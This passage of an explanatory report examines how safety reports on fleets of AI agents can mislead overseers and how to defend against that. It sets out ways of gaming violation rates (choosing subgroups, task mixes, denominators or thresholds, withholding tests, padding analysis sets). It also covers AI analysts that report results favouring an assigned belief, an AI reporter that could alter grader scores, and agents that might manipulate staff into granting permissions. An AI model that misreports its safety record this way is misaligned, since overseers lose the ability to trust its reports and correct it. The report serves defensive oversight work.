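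People also seem to find statements with high naturalness scores more persuasive. When Agmon and colleagues asked 50 people how strongly they would recommend various supporting statements to someone writing an article about the claim, the statements with the highest scores got significantly better ratings than those with middling scores. The statements covering the most data came top most often, followed closely by the most statistically significant ones.

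A large subgroup and a significant difference are no evidence that the reporter chose the subgroup fairly, because the algorithm searches for subgroups with those qualities. An overseer might still see them as signs that the result is reliable.

Agmon and colleagues intended the tool partly for critics, who can use it to find subgroups that contradict a claim. In data on 5.8 million flights, more delays occurred on Mondays than on Saturdays. The algorithm found 2,300 subgroups that supported the false claim that Saturdays were worse. It found 6,488 that supported the true claim, and the top naturalness score among these was much higher. An overseer with access to the logs could use the same search to find subgroups that support a developer's claim and subgroups that contradict it.

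### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is for the overseer to choose the subgroups, ideally before anyone has seen the results. This prevents a reporter from searching thousands of subgroups. The overseer must also require the denominator for each subgroup. In 2021, the US road safety regulator ordered manufacturers to report crashes involving automated driving but not the distance driven. As Goodall points out, researchers can't calculate crash rates from those reports alone.

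When subgroups are ranges of a number, such as task length, someone also has to choose the cut-offs. Alipourfard and colleagues warn that narrow ranges may contain too few cases to give a reliable result, while wide ones may combine very different cases. If an overseer asks for violation rates by task length without specifying the cut-offs, the reporter can look for ones that produce a favourable comparison.

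Even with fixed strata, the reporter usually decides which tasks belong in each one. Suppose the reporter moves 50 of the new version's 200 write-access violations to the read-only group, perhaps because those agents had permission to write but mostly read files. The new version's write-access rate falls from 2.0% to about 1.5%, below the old version's 1.6%. The read-only rate rises to about 0.16%, but an overseer worried mainly about live systems may pay less attention to that. The boundary between the groups therefore needs a definition that a computer can check, such as whether the agent had credentials to change a live system.

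Fixed strata can also miss new dangers. An overseer who separated tasks by access might not notice that all the serious violations came from agents working with one customer's software. Adding more strata helps, but each then contains fewer cases. If a stratum has 300 tasks and no severe events, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on their rate, which may be far too high to be reassuring.

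**Standardising to a fixed mix of tasks** removes the effect of a changing mix and still produces a single number. If half of all tasks had write access, the standardised rate in the invented week would be 1.05% for the new version and 0.84% for the old one. If a tenth had write access, the rates would be 0.29% and about 0.23%. The new version is 25% worse under either mix because it is 25% worse both on tasks with write access and on tasks without it.

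The choice of mix matters more when each version has the lower rate in a different stratum. Suppose the new version's read-only rate were 0.05% instead of 0.10%, making it lower than the old version's, while its write-access rate remained higher. The new version would then have the lower standardised rate whenever write-access tasks made up less than about 7% of the mix. A reporter free to choose the mix could therefore choose which version looks safer. The overseer should set the mix, based on the work the agents will do next, and should still ask for the rate in each stratum and the actual number of violations.

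Comparing versions on the same tasks avoids part of the problem. The deployment simulation developed by Williams and colleagues can do this by replaying the same conversations with several models. Randomly assigning tasks to versions has a similar effect, apart from chance differences. In both cases, each version gets the same or nearly the same mix of tasks, so splitting the results by features of the original request can't produce a large reversal of the overall comparison. A reporter could still choose a favourable subgroup, or group the results by what the agent did.

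An overseer can also scan the logs for every reversal. An algorithm by Alipourfard and colleagues fits one trend to all the data, then splits the data by another attribute and fits a trend to each subgroup. It flags cases where the overall direction differs from the average direction in the subgroups. On data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, it confirmed one known reversal and found several new ones.

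Scans can produce long lists of reversals, partly because many are duplicates. For example, if only one team's agents have write access, splitting by team and splitting by access give the same reversal. Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, found that 20.3% to 47.8% of the reversals in the real datasets they tested were redundant in this way. Their method groups the duplicates and can handle millions of records.

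Some reversals will appear even if nobody has manipulated anything. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan generated random probabilities for three yes-or-no variables and found a reversal in about 4.3% of cases. Earlier researchers had obtained about 1.7% and 2.7% by generating the probabilities differently. Real logs aren't random, so these figures give only a rough idea of how common reversals are, but they suggest that a reversal isn't evidence of misconduct.

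A scan can't determine which side of a reversal is right. It would flag both the split by access in the invented week and the split by difficulty in the inverse example, so the overseer would still need to know how the tasks and labels were assigned. It also can't find a reversal that depends on something the log doesn't record.

A **support score** is the share of comparable ways of cutting the data that agree with a claim. *MithraDetective* (Nagafuchi, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that does this for trends. The user specifies a range of starting points and a range of end points, and the system calculates the share of all start-end pairs for which the claim is true. The claim that summers in Detroit are colder than winters scored 0.001. Some summer hours were colder than some winter hours, but almost all pairs contradict the claim.

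Suppose an agent's weekly violation rates were 0.25%, 0.31%, 0.40% and 0.28% in one month and 0.29%, 0.33%, 0.30% and 0.36% in the next. A reporter could compare the third week of the first month with the first week of the second and say that the rate had fallen by more than a quarter. But of the 16 ways to pair a week from the first month with a week from the second, only six show a fall. This gives a support score of 6/16, or 0.375, so the data don't show a clear improvement.

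The score depends on which comparisons are included. In MithraDetective, the user sets the ranges, so a reporter could raise the score by leaving out the first two weeks and the fourth. MithraDetective also covers only claims about a change between two points. Agmon and colleagues describe a related system, OREO, that scores claims about subgroups by counting the subgroups that agree with the claim and giving larger ones more weight. But OREO was slow on datasets with many attributes, and its researchers had tested it with at most 12.

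A high support score can also hide a serious problem, because it depends on how many of the possible cuts support a conclusion, regardless of how serious the exceptions are. Suppose a new version had fewer violations in every department, region and month but had begun to destroy data in the small share of tasks with write access to live systems. Nearly all the cuts would still show the new version as safer.

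## The case for fixing metric definitions in advance

An overseer can fix the subgroups and every other choice in a safety report in advance. **Precommitment** means recording the metric, its data and its decision threshold before anyone can see the results. A reporter that could have chosen from 243 possible reports on the same week after reading the logs would then have only one.

Fixing the definition in advance stops the reporter from choosing a metric after seeing the results, but it doesn't ensure that the metric is a good one. A reporter who has read last month's logs knows that a rate per action will look better than a rate per task, and could commit to the rate per action today and publish a flattering figure every week for years. It therefore matters who writes the plan as well as when they write it.

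### Three kinds of advance plan

A **preregistration** is a dated record of what someone intends to measure, and it can be short. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, note that some plans in economics are just a list of regressions.

**A full analysis plan** specifies what the analyst will do with every possible result. In an example from Sarfati and Vilfort, researchers test whether a deworming treatment improves school attendance. If it does, they will check whether the effect lasts into the following year, and if it doesn't, they will look at the children's health instead. Few real plans are this complete. A 31-page plan for a study of sleep among the urban poor left one analysis partly open, because the researchers couldn't predict how participants would respond to a change in the way the study displayed their pay.

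An overseer also needs the plan to include a decision rule. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a plan that fixes both the estimator and the rule for choosing a policy based on the estimate. If a safety plan defines the violation rate but not the level at which the agents must stop, the reporter can argue afterwards that 2% is acceptable.

An overseer who writes the plan can rule out definitions that always make the results look better, such as the rate per action. But the overseer usually knows less about the system than the reporter does, and might ask for a figure that can't be calculated from the logs.

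### Why a plan helps when interests differ

Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, model this problem as a game between a decision-maker, such as a drug regulator, and an analyst, such as the drug's manufacturer. The analyst always wants a more favourable decision. The game has four steps:

1. The decision-maker commits to a rule for deciding, based on the analyst's plan and whatever results the analyst reports.
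2. The analyst, who has private knowledge about which trials are feasible or which effects are likely, sends the plan.
3. The analyst sees the available results and chooses which ones to report.
4. The decision-maker applies the rule.

The analyst can withhold results but can't falsify them. The decision-maker doesn't know which results exist, so the analyst can claim that a missing trial never took place. If the decision-maker knew which results existed, they could demand all of them and refuse approval if any were missing.

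Kasy and Spiess prove that a decision rule can work in this game only if it meets two conditions. First, reporting an extra result must never hurt the analyst, who would otherwise withhold it. Second, the analyst must expect to do best by sending a plan that reflects what it really knows.

If the analyst shares its private knowledge only after seeing the data, no workable rule can use that knowledge, because the analyst would claim to have known whatever made the results look best. Sending a plan beforehand makes some of that knowledge usable. The plan is unnecessary if both sides want the same decision, since the analyst then has no reason to mislead.

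A plan written by the decision-maker alone wastes the analyst's knowledge too. For hypothesis tests, the best arrangement is a compromise in which the decision-maker sets the acceptable rate of false positives and the analyst chooses any test that meets it. If the analyst later withholds a result that the test needs, the decision-maker assumes the worst about that result. A later section examines this rule.

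### An example with three test results

Suppose an overseer will give a new version of an agent write access if tests show that it is safer than the old one. Tests A, B and C each produce a score in standard errors. The score averages zero if the new version is no safer, and higher scores are better. The overseer adds the reported scores, divides by the square root of the number of tests reported, and approves the new version if the result is above 1.645. If the reporter always reports all three scores, a version that is no safer has a 5% chance of approval.

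This time, A is 1.9, B is −0.6 and C is 0.4. The reporter can show any of seven subsets.

| Tests shown | Combined score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.90 | Approve |
| A and C | 1.63 | Refuse |
| A, B and C | 0.98 | Refuse |
| A and B | 0.92 | Refuse |
| C | 0.40 | Refuse |
| B and C | −0.14 | Refuse |
| B | −0.60 | Refuse |

The reporter shows A, and the overseer can't tell whether the company ran the other two. A reporter that always shows the best subset would win approval for about 18% of versions that are no safer, instead of 5%. In a similar example with ten possible results, some of which may be unavailable, Kasy and Spiess find that the false positive rate rises to nearly 50%.

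If the overseer insisted on all three tests and the software for test C were broken, even a much safer version could never pass. With an advance plan, the reporter can declare that C is unavailable and commit to showing A and B. A version that is no safer still has a 5% chance of approval. A version that is safer by 1.5 standard errors on each test has a 68% chance of approval with two tests and 83% with three. So a reporter that doesn't yet know the scores and expects similar results on each test has no reason to lie about whether C is available.

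The model assumes that the reporter does not falsify results, but an AI reporter that also runs the grader could change the scores. Kasy and Spiess acknowledge that the model also leaves out the effort of writing plans, hostile reviewers who ask for more results, and the effect of repeated dealings on the reporter's reputation.

### A complete metric for a fleet of agents

The company and the overseer in the invented week of 100,000 tasks could have agreed on the following plan before Monday.

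| Clause | What the plan specifies | Choice it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | A task has a violation if the agent reads, changes, sends or deletes anything outside its recorded permissions, even if it later undoes the action. Deleting or overwriting data without permission is a destructive event, even if a backup exists. | Dropping repaired violations, or basing severity on the final loss |
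| Grader version | One named model version labels every task, with its instructions and settings on file. Staff relabel 500 random tasks a week and publish the disagreements. | Rewording the instructions until the rate falls |
| Denominator | All tasks that start, including any that a monitor stops. | Excluding awkward tasks, or counting per action |
| Strata | Tasks in which the agent ever holds credentials to change a live system, and all other tasks. The report gives both rates. | Hiding risky work in a pooled rate, or reweighting the groups |
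| Window | Every week from Monday to Sunday, by the time the task starts. | Picking a quiet week |
| Missing data | A task without a log or a label counts as a violation. | Losing inconvenient logs |
| Stopping rule | The grader labels each task once, and the report comes out on the following Wednesday. | Rerunning the grader, or waiting for better results |
| Alarm threshold | The company suspends write access after any destructive event, or if the write-access violation rate exceeds 1.8%. | Choosing a convenient baseline, or excusing a bad result |
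| Amendments | The overseer must approve each change, which applies only to weeks that haven't begun. Reports show the old and new figures side by side for four weeks. | Changing a definition to fit the results |
| Order of figures | Destructive events come first, then the write-access rate, then the read-only rate. | Opening with the safest-looking figure |

The 1.8% threshold allows for chance variation around the old version's rate of 1.6%. If 10,000 write-access tasks were independent and the true rate was still 1.6%, the measured rate would exceed 1.8% in about one week in 20. If the true rate was 2.0%, it would exceed 1.8% in about 92% of weeks. Correlated tasks would cause more false alarms. The invented week had a rate of 2.0% and three destructive events, so it would have triggered the alarm on both grounds.

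Even under this plan, the company still decides what counts as one task, so it could split a job into ten pieces and lower the rate. The grader could also change without anyone editing the plan, since providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Vaccaro recommends recording the date of access and keeping complete inputs and outputs, which would at least let someone investigate later.

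### Advance plans in AI research

Vaccaro proposes that researchers preregister experiments with AI agents, specifying exact model versions, verbatim prompts, and rules for handling refusals and malformed answers. If a model grades the results, researchers must also fix its version and instructions. The plan can include conditional steps, such as using harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a similar protocol for AI evaluations generally. Evaluators file a time-stamped plan before collecting data and explain every deviation in the final report.

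An industrial control study shows both the benefits and the difficulties of fixing metric definitions in advance. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had a language model set purity targets for a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture. A safety gate simulated the next 30 minutes under each proposal and blocked it if it would break any of nine limits. Rosenthal reports that he fixed five metrics and four possible verdicts before he ran the agent.

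The agent's near-worst error was about 35% of a conventional controller's when the column started far from its targets, but its error was about ten times the controller's when the column started on target and the agent had to handle a disturbance. Someone choosing what to report after seeing these results could have published only the first. Rosenthal also scored his predictions, including the ones that failed. He had expected the gate never to intervene under normal operating conditions, but in three of five scenarios it blocked 110 of 120 proposals.

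One of the fixed metrics, the share of unsafe proposals that the gate caught, became meaningless during the project. The original design included a separate detector so that each system could be checked against the other. Rosenthal dropped the detector, so a proposal counted as unsafe only if the gate flagged it, and the catch rate became 100% by construction. The plan required a rate above 70% to conclude that the gate was the study's main contribution. Rosenthal reported the 100% with a warning that it was not a real success, but a less careful reporter could have claimed to pass a threshold set in advance.

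He also had to amend the gate partway through, because tiny numerical errors made acceptable starting conditions count as violations. He added a tolerance of one millionth, explained why, and left the recorded margins unchanged. If the plan had forbidden all amendments, he would have had to leave an obvious error in place.

### Testing on a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration normally works because the data don't exist yet. But a researcher who uses a language model to label data can try every prompt in private and then register the best one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, by Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, proposes that the researcher finalise the procedure on current models, register it with a list of eligible model families, and run the real test on the first eligible model released afterwards.

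The researchers tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020, which the researchers assumed were all human-written, as AI-generated or not. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food logs to judge which day had fewer calories; the correct answer was the second day in about 50% of pairs. The researchers counted a false result, or "hack", whenever a model put the share of AI-generated reviews at 3% or more, or the share of pairs in which the second day had fewer calories at 53% or more.

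Across 20 models and 11 ways of running them, the false result disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%, 95% CI 54% to 88%) and 32 of 44 for the food logs (72.7%, 95% CI 58% to 84%). In the part of the study that the researchers preregistered, it disappeared in six of seven cases. Even if a dishonest researcher registered the most promising configuration, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of false results.

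In the published results for the food logs, about 24% of all valid combinations of model and configuration gave a false result. A configuration that gave a false result on one model did so again on the next 27% of the time, so selecting it brought almost no advantage over this baseline. For the peer reviews, the baseline was about 12% and the repeat rate about 26%, so some of the bias carried over to the next model.

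Some of the false results the protocol blocked were probably due to chance. In 100 independent comparisons, a model with no bias would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Testing the same model on new food logs might therefore have removed many of the false results too. The researchers set the threshold low to detect small shifts. They also found that real effects reappeared about as often in tests with a different model as in repeat tests with the same one.

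For a safety report, a developer could register its grading instructions, then apply them with the next eligible model released. The average wait in the study would have been 14.5 days, which is acceptable for a release decision but awkward for a weekly report. The list of eligible models should exclude the developer's own, because the developer can test those privately before releasing them. Changing graders also makes this month's violation rate harder to compare with last month's.

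### Harms that nobody foresaw

A fixed metric can't count a kind of harm that its definition leaves out. If agents began manipulating employees into granting them permissions, there might be no violations to count under the plan above, because each agent would then act within its permissions. The report therefore needs a separate section, labelled as exploratory, for anything the plan didn't cover. Findings in that section should be able to raise new concerns but not dismiss existing ones, because otherwise a reporter whose result exceeded 1.8% could use the section to explain that result away.

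An unplanned finding can be real, but ordinary statistics often exaggerate the evidence for it. Sarfati and Vilfort show that this happens even when the researcher is honest, because the finding is reported only if the data come out a certain way. They ask the researcher to state the "deviation set", the results that would have led to the extra analysis, and then calculate how surprising the actual result is within that set.

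Suppose a reporter notices that the new version looks safer in the sales department, with a score of 1.9, but would have mentioned this only if the score exceeded 1.645. If there is no real difference, a score of at least 1.9 has a probability of 2.9%, and a score above 1.645 has a probability of 5%. Given that only scores above 1.645 would be reported, the corrected probability is 0.029/0.05, or about 57%, so the result is hardly evidence of a difference. The correction matters most for scores just above the threshold. A score of 4 would still have a corrected probability of only about 0.06%.

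No correction is needed if the reason for the extra analysis had nothing to do with the data, such as an honest oversight in the plan. The method also depends on an accurate description of the deviation set. A reporter that had looked at 20 departments would have to include all of them, and one with a stake in the result might not. Sarfati and Vilfort suggest that journals adopt standard cut-offs, which an overseer could do too. None of this is needed to act on confirmed harm, such as a single verified case of an agent destroying a database in a way nobody expected.

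### Optimising against a known metric

A developer that knows the metric can train its agents to score well on it. Fixing the metric in advance makes this easier, because the metric doesn't change. The training may make the agents safer, but it may also teach them to do harm that the grader doesn't recognise.

The overseer could respond by keeping a second metric secret. It could write the definition before the week begins, lodge it with a third party, and reveal it once the logs are complete. The overseer has to commit in advance too, because otherwise the developer could reasonably suspect it of choosing the harshest metric afterwards. A secret metric works only if the logs are detailed enough to calculate it, and the developer will know it after its first use. It also seems unfair to suspend agents for breaking an unannounced limit, so a bad result might lead to an investigation first.

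A known threshold creates a similar problem, since a reporter whose rate is just above 1.8% has a strong reason to decide that a few violations were mislabelled. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (Jagadeesan and Viviano, 2025) studies this problem in scientific journals. In its model, the best policy raises the bar for guaranteed publication and publishes some results just below that bar at random, so that researchers gain less by exaggerating, though some manipulation still occurs. By analogy, an overseer could inspect the logs at random when the rate is slightly below the threshold, and more often the closer the rate is to it.

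Jagadeesan and Viviano also find that journals shouldn't always require preregistered experiments, because researchers may respond to the added burden by doing fewer studies. That is a good reason to keep plans short when safety reports are voluntary, but a much weaker one when a company must report to keep its agents running.

### Plans written after a private look

A company can analyse its data first and write the "advance" plan afterwards. This is easy with agent logs, because the company has them as soon as the agents run. Vaccaro would require researchers to confirm that data collection hasn't started and to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Researchers can lie about both, though a written record makes lying riskier.

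The best protection is for the plan to cover only tasks that haven't happened yet, with a date that the reporter can't alter. OpenAI's final forecasts for GPT-5.4 came after the model's release, so readers had to rely on the team's assurance that nobody had looked at the outcomes. A weekly safety report can avoid this problem, because next week's logs don't exist. (Whether people keep to such plans is a separate question, which a later section examines using evidence from medicine, economics and finance.)

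Even an honest plan fixes only one of many defensible versions of a metric, and another version might have supported a different decision. Vaccaro suggests preregistering a set of versions and a rule for combining them, such as taking the worst result. The reporter would then have to publish the results for every version, including those that made the agents look less safe.

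## The case for reporting every defensible analysis

Publishing every version of a metric also makes sense when nobody agreed on one in advance. On this view, reasonable people could defend several definitions of a violation rate, so no single one takes priority. An honest report would show the results of all the defensible analyses and where its headline figure falls among them.

### What an overseer would see

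A **multiverse analysis** lists the reasonable options for each choice and runs every combination that makes sense. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, tried this on a published claim that women's fertility affects how religious they are, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original study had a p-value of 0.012. Of the 120 reasonable combinations of choices, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile, only seven gave a significant result.

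Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed the **specification curve**, which plots such results from lowest to highest and marks underneath each one the choices that produced it. The table does the same for the invented week of 100,000 agent tasks, using two of the reporter's choices.

| Violation rate | Do violations that the agent undid count? | Tasks covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | No | All tasks |
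| 0.29% | Yes | All tasks |
| 0.35% | No | Read-only and write-access groups, weighted equally |
| 0.60% | No | Write-access tasks only |
| 1.05% | Yes | Read-only and write-access groups, weighted equally |
| 2.00% | Yes | Write-access tasks only |

If the company's headline is 0.15%, the overseer can see that it is the lowest of the six rates. The highest is 13 times as large, whereas the margin of error on the 0.29% figure is about 0.03 percentage points. If the overseer's limit is 0.5%, the choice of tasks matters most, because the rate for all tasks is always below the limit and the write-access rate is always above it.

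These six rates aren't all relevant to the same question, though. An overseer deciding whether to extend write access needs the write-access rate, and the other four rows are irrelevant to that decision. A multiverse analysis is most useful once the overseer has decided what the figure will be used for.

### Experiments with AI analysts

Mapping a multiverse of defensible analyses used to take a lot of work. In one finance project, 164 research teams spent about 27 person-years testing the same six hypotheses on the same data. In 2026, several research groups gave similar tasks to AI agents.

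Bertran and colleagues used three datasets, each with one hypothesis and one specified quantity to estimate. The first was used to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, and 20 of 29 human teams had found significant evidence of this bias. Another concerned programmers working with AI assistance, and the third concerned television news and political views. The AI analysts ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each was given one of five personas, ranging from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that openly encouraged a search for support. An AI auditor read the full transcripts of all 4,946 runs and passed 67% of them.

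Analysts with the same data often reached opposite conclusions. The share that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking persona than under the most sceptical one. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the most confirmation-seeking persona and 23% under the neutral one. These rejections narrowed the gap in support for the hypothesis but didn't close it.

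Miao and colleagues found a larger effect from beliefs alone. They studied four questions, including whether coffee affects health and whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. For each question, 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a short paragraph stating one belief, and 20 received one stating the opposing belief. All had instructions to analyse the data rigorously.

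On immigration, 42 human teams with opposing views had already analysed the same data, and the two camps' average estimates differed by 0.028. The agents' estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. A gap of 0.008 remained even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to break any real link with welfare attitudes.

The agents worked in ten rounds and could see their earlier results. The anti-immigration and pro-immigration agents started with nearly identical estimates, which diverged as the agents chose what to try next and diverged further when each agent picked one result to report. For example, two agents got nearly the same small negative estimate from a simple analysis. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and planned to adjust for them.

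Human reviewers were nearly as lenient as the AI reviewer, which had passed 86% of the reports. Three people with PhD-level statistical training rated each report in a sample of 40, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%).

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. The **m-value** is the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of a randomly drawn analysis, then:

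m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

The doubling allows for a result that is extreme in either direction. An overseer who worries only that a report looks too safe can choose that direction beforehand and skip the doubling.

Suppose a company reports a violation rate of 0.15%, and the overseer obtains 200 other defensible analyses of the same logs. If four of them give a rate of 0.15% or lower, m is 4/200, or 0.02. (The two-sided version would be 0.04.) If the analyses are independent, the true value of m could plausibly be between about 0.005 and 0.05. If they came from only a few agents, the uncertainty would be larger, because each agent tends to make similar choices across its analyses.

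A low m is mainly a reason to ask the company to justify its choices. It doesn't prove that the company searched for a good result, since an unusual analysis can also be the best one. A reporter that picked one defensible analysis at random would get an m below 0.05 about 5% of the time, while one that tried 20 at random and reported the safest would get an m that low about 64% of the time. An m of 0.02 also doesn't mean the system has a 2% chance of being safe.

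**Agentic Bootstrap** is the method that Miao and colleagues use to estimate m:

1. A language model writes personas for opposing beliefs and a neutral one.
2. Several independent agents with each persona analyse the data and log every analysis they try, including the ones they wouldn't have reported.
3. Reviewing agents repair errors where they can and discard analyses with serious flaws.
4. The remaining results form the reference distribution, and the share at least as extreme as the reported claim gives m.

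For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 analyses for about $100, and 4,392 of them passed review. The central 95% of the results ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. On average, this range of effects was about 2.8 times as wide as the confidence interval of a single analysis.

The researchers then calculated m for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. If these had been typical draws from the reference distribution, about 5% would have had an m below 0.05. In fact 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant ones. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting, which is plausible. But about 20% of the human analyses used types of method that the agents never tried, so some may look extreme only because people and agents work differently.

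None of these experiments used the safety logs of AI agents. Miao and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to AI evaluations, where a conclusion can depend on which benchmark or metric the evaluator chooses.

### A study that found stable estimates

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same immigration question to two newer agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent completed 20 runs with a neutral prompt and 20 with a prompt telling it that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The assigned belief changed which methods the agents used but hardly affected their estimates. For both agents, the average effect moved from −0.008 to −0.007, slightly away from the assigned belief.

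This seems to contradict the 72% result, but the two studies measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models that each run produced and compared one belief with a neutral prompt. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs and looked only at the result each agent chose to report. An agent can report a favorable result even when the average of all its results hasn't changed. Selective reporting probably isn't the whole explanation, because the averages in Miao and colleagues' study had also diverged by the tenth round. Their agents also ran on a different AI model and had to keep searching while seeing earlier results.

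Alizadeh and colleagues also told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates again changed little, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. Codex went from 3 to 5. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code had quoted a decision rule from its own plan, such as requiring four of six estimates to be significant, in ten of its 20 conclusions. Under the new instruction, it did so in only two.

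An overseer could therefore receive an accurate range of violation rates and a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. Fixing the decision rule in advance would help, for example by requiring a suspension if more than a quarter of the analyses produce a rate above the limit.

### Who decides what is defensible

A reporter that controls the list of defensible analyses can leave out the unflattering ones. To limit this problem, Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, divide the work among separate agents. One agent lists the possible choices in a published study. Another rates whether each option is justified by theory, statistically valid and different from the others. A third runs the combinations, and a fourth checks the code. Across ten management-journal papers, the median cost was $56 per paper.

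The rating agents judged 952 options valid, 281 invalid and 624 questionable. The researchers kept the questionable ones and flagged them. These make up about a third of the options, so a stricter or more lenient auditor could change the range considerably. Human experts don't provide a clear standard either, since the human reviewers in Miao and colleagues' study often disagreed about whether an analysis had a serious flaw.

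The best reply is to have someone other than the reporter decide which analyses to include, before anyone sees the results. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applies this approach to 324 papers. An agent sets the full list of analyses before any agent runs an alternative to the original, and no agent checks its own work. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) proposes auditing each option separately instead of passing or failing a whole run. An overseer could then reject one bad exclusion rule without discarding the rest of the analysis.

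The reruns that Gunsilius and colleagues used to detect selection can also correct for it, without any list of analyses. The correction multiplies the agent's p-value by the ratio estimated from the reruns. In their immigration example the ratio was 2.42, so a p-value of 0.02 would become about 0.048. On simulated data with no real effects, four agents asked for a compelling finding reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, and the correction lowered the false positive rate to near 5%. But the method assumes that the agent accurately describes the analysis it ran, and an overseer may not want to assume this when the agent has a stake in the result.

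### Padding and equal weights

A reporter can also make its headline result look ordinary by adding analyses similar to the one that produced it. In the earlier example, four of 200 analyses looked as safe as the report. If the company adds 200 minor variants of its own analysis, all with rates of 0.15% or lower, the share becomes 204 of 400 and m rises from 0.02 to 0.51. Each variant might pass an audit, since a cut-off of 31 minutes is as defensible as one of 30.

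Removing exact duplicates wouldn't stop this, because the variants differ slightly. The overseer could instead group analyses that make essentially the same choices and count each group once, or ignore the company's set and commission an independent sample.

Even without padding, the result of weighting every analysis equally depends on how finely someone divides the options. Three of the six rates in the table are above the 0.5% limit. If the list had two definitions of "undone", with nearly the same rates, four of nine rates would be above the limit. The share would fall from 50% to 44% even though the logs had not changed.

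Counting analyses can also give weight to ones that share a serious flaw. In one of Gao and Xiao's ten papers, 91 of 192 analyses (47%) supported the published conclusion, but only one of the 91 also passed a placebo test, which checks for an effect where there should be none. An overseer who saw only the 47% figure would have missed this.

Showing how much each choice matters is often more useful. In another of the papers, the conclusion held in 58% of analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. A reader can then ask which definition is right. Similarly, if an overseer thinks an unauthorised action counts even when the agent undoes it, they can ignore half the rows in the table, whatever weights the company proposes.

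### Sampling agents with the reporter's habits

If the sampling agents share the reporter's bias, a biased report will look typical. Suppose the company's model almost always leaves out undone violations, and the overseer samples analyses from copies of that model. Perhaps 120 of the 200 analyses would then look as safe as the report, giving an m of 0.6.

AI analysts do share habits like this. Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about trading in a stock-market fund, closely following the finance project with 164 human teams. All 150 agents estimated change over time by fitting a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams had instead used relative changes from one period to the next. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this difference. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, gave the original project's tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which also mostly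 fitted trend lines. Its estimates varied less than the human ones and differed systematically from them on the more complex tasks. Close agreement among AI analysts can therefore reflect a shared default instead of a reliable answer.

Using several models helps offset some of each model's habits. To measure market efficiency, 87% of Gao and Xiao's Claude Sonnet agents used one kind of statistic, while all the Claude Opus agents used another. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their reference distribution with GPT-5.4, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. This suggests that m doesn't depend heavily on which of these two models does the sampling, but both could still share a blind spot. Adding a few human analysts would be a useful check for that.

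The agents also need to work separately. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents that weren't isolated found and copied one another's work. When the researchers later showed agents the five top-rated reports, many switched methods for no apparent reason. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. So the agents an overseer uses to sample analyses should not see the company's report before they finish.

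Independent analysts will still share an error if they all use the same labelled logs. If the grader missed half the violations of every kind, all six rates in the table would be half their true values, and the headline would still be the lowest of the six. The overseer could treat the grader as another choice and have three models label the tasks, which would give 18 rates. But no choice of grader or method can recover tasks the company left out of the logs.

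## The case for reading a missing figure as the worst one

An overseer can learn something from what a company leaves out of its safety report. Since the early 1980s, economists have argued that if a seller could cheaply prove that its product is good but doesn't, the product is probably bad. This argument supports having the overseer list the figures it requires and assume the worst possible value for any that are missing.

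### How silence unravels

Suppose four companies run agents with violation rates of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. Each company knows its own rate and can either prove it or say nothing. The overseer knows the four rates but not which company has which, and it gives more freedom to agents it expects to have lower rates.

If nobody discloses, the overseer expects 2.5% from every company. The companies with rates of 1% and 2% then gain by proving them. The two silent companies now average 3.5%, so the company with a rate of 3% gains by disclosing too. Only the company with a rate of 4% stays silent, so the overseer knows its rate anyway.

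This result is known as **unravelling**. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If labels must be true, a rational buyer who reads "at least six apples" will conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same logic, an overseer should read "below 3%" as only just below 3%. The result doesn't depend on competition or reputation, since Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again.

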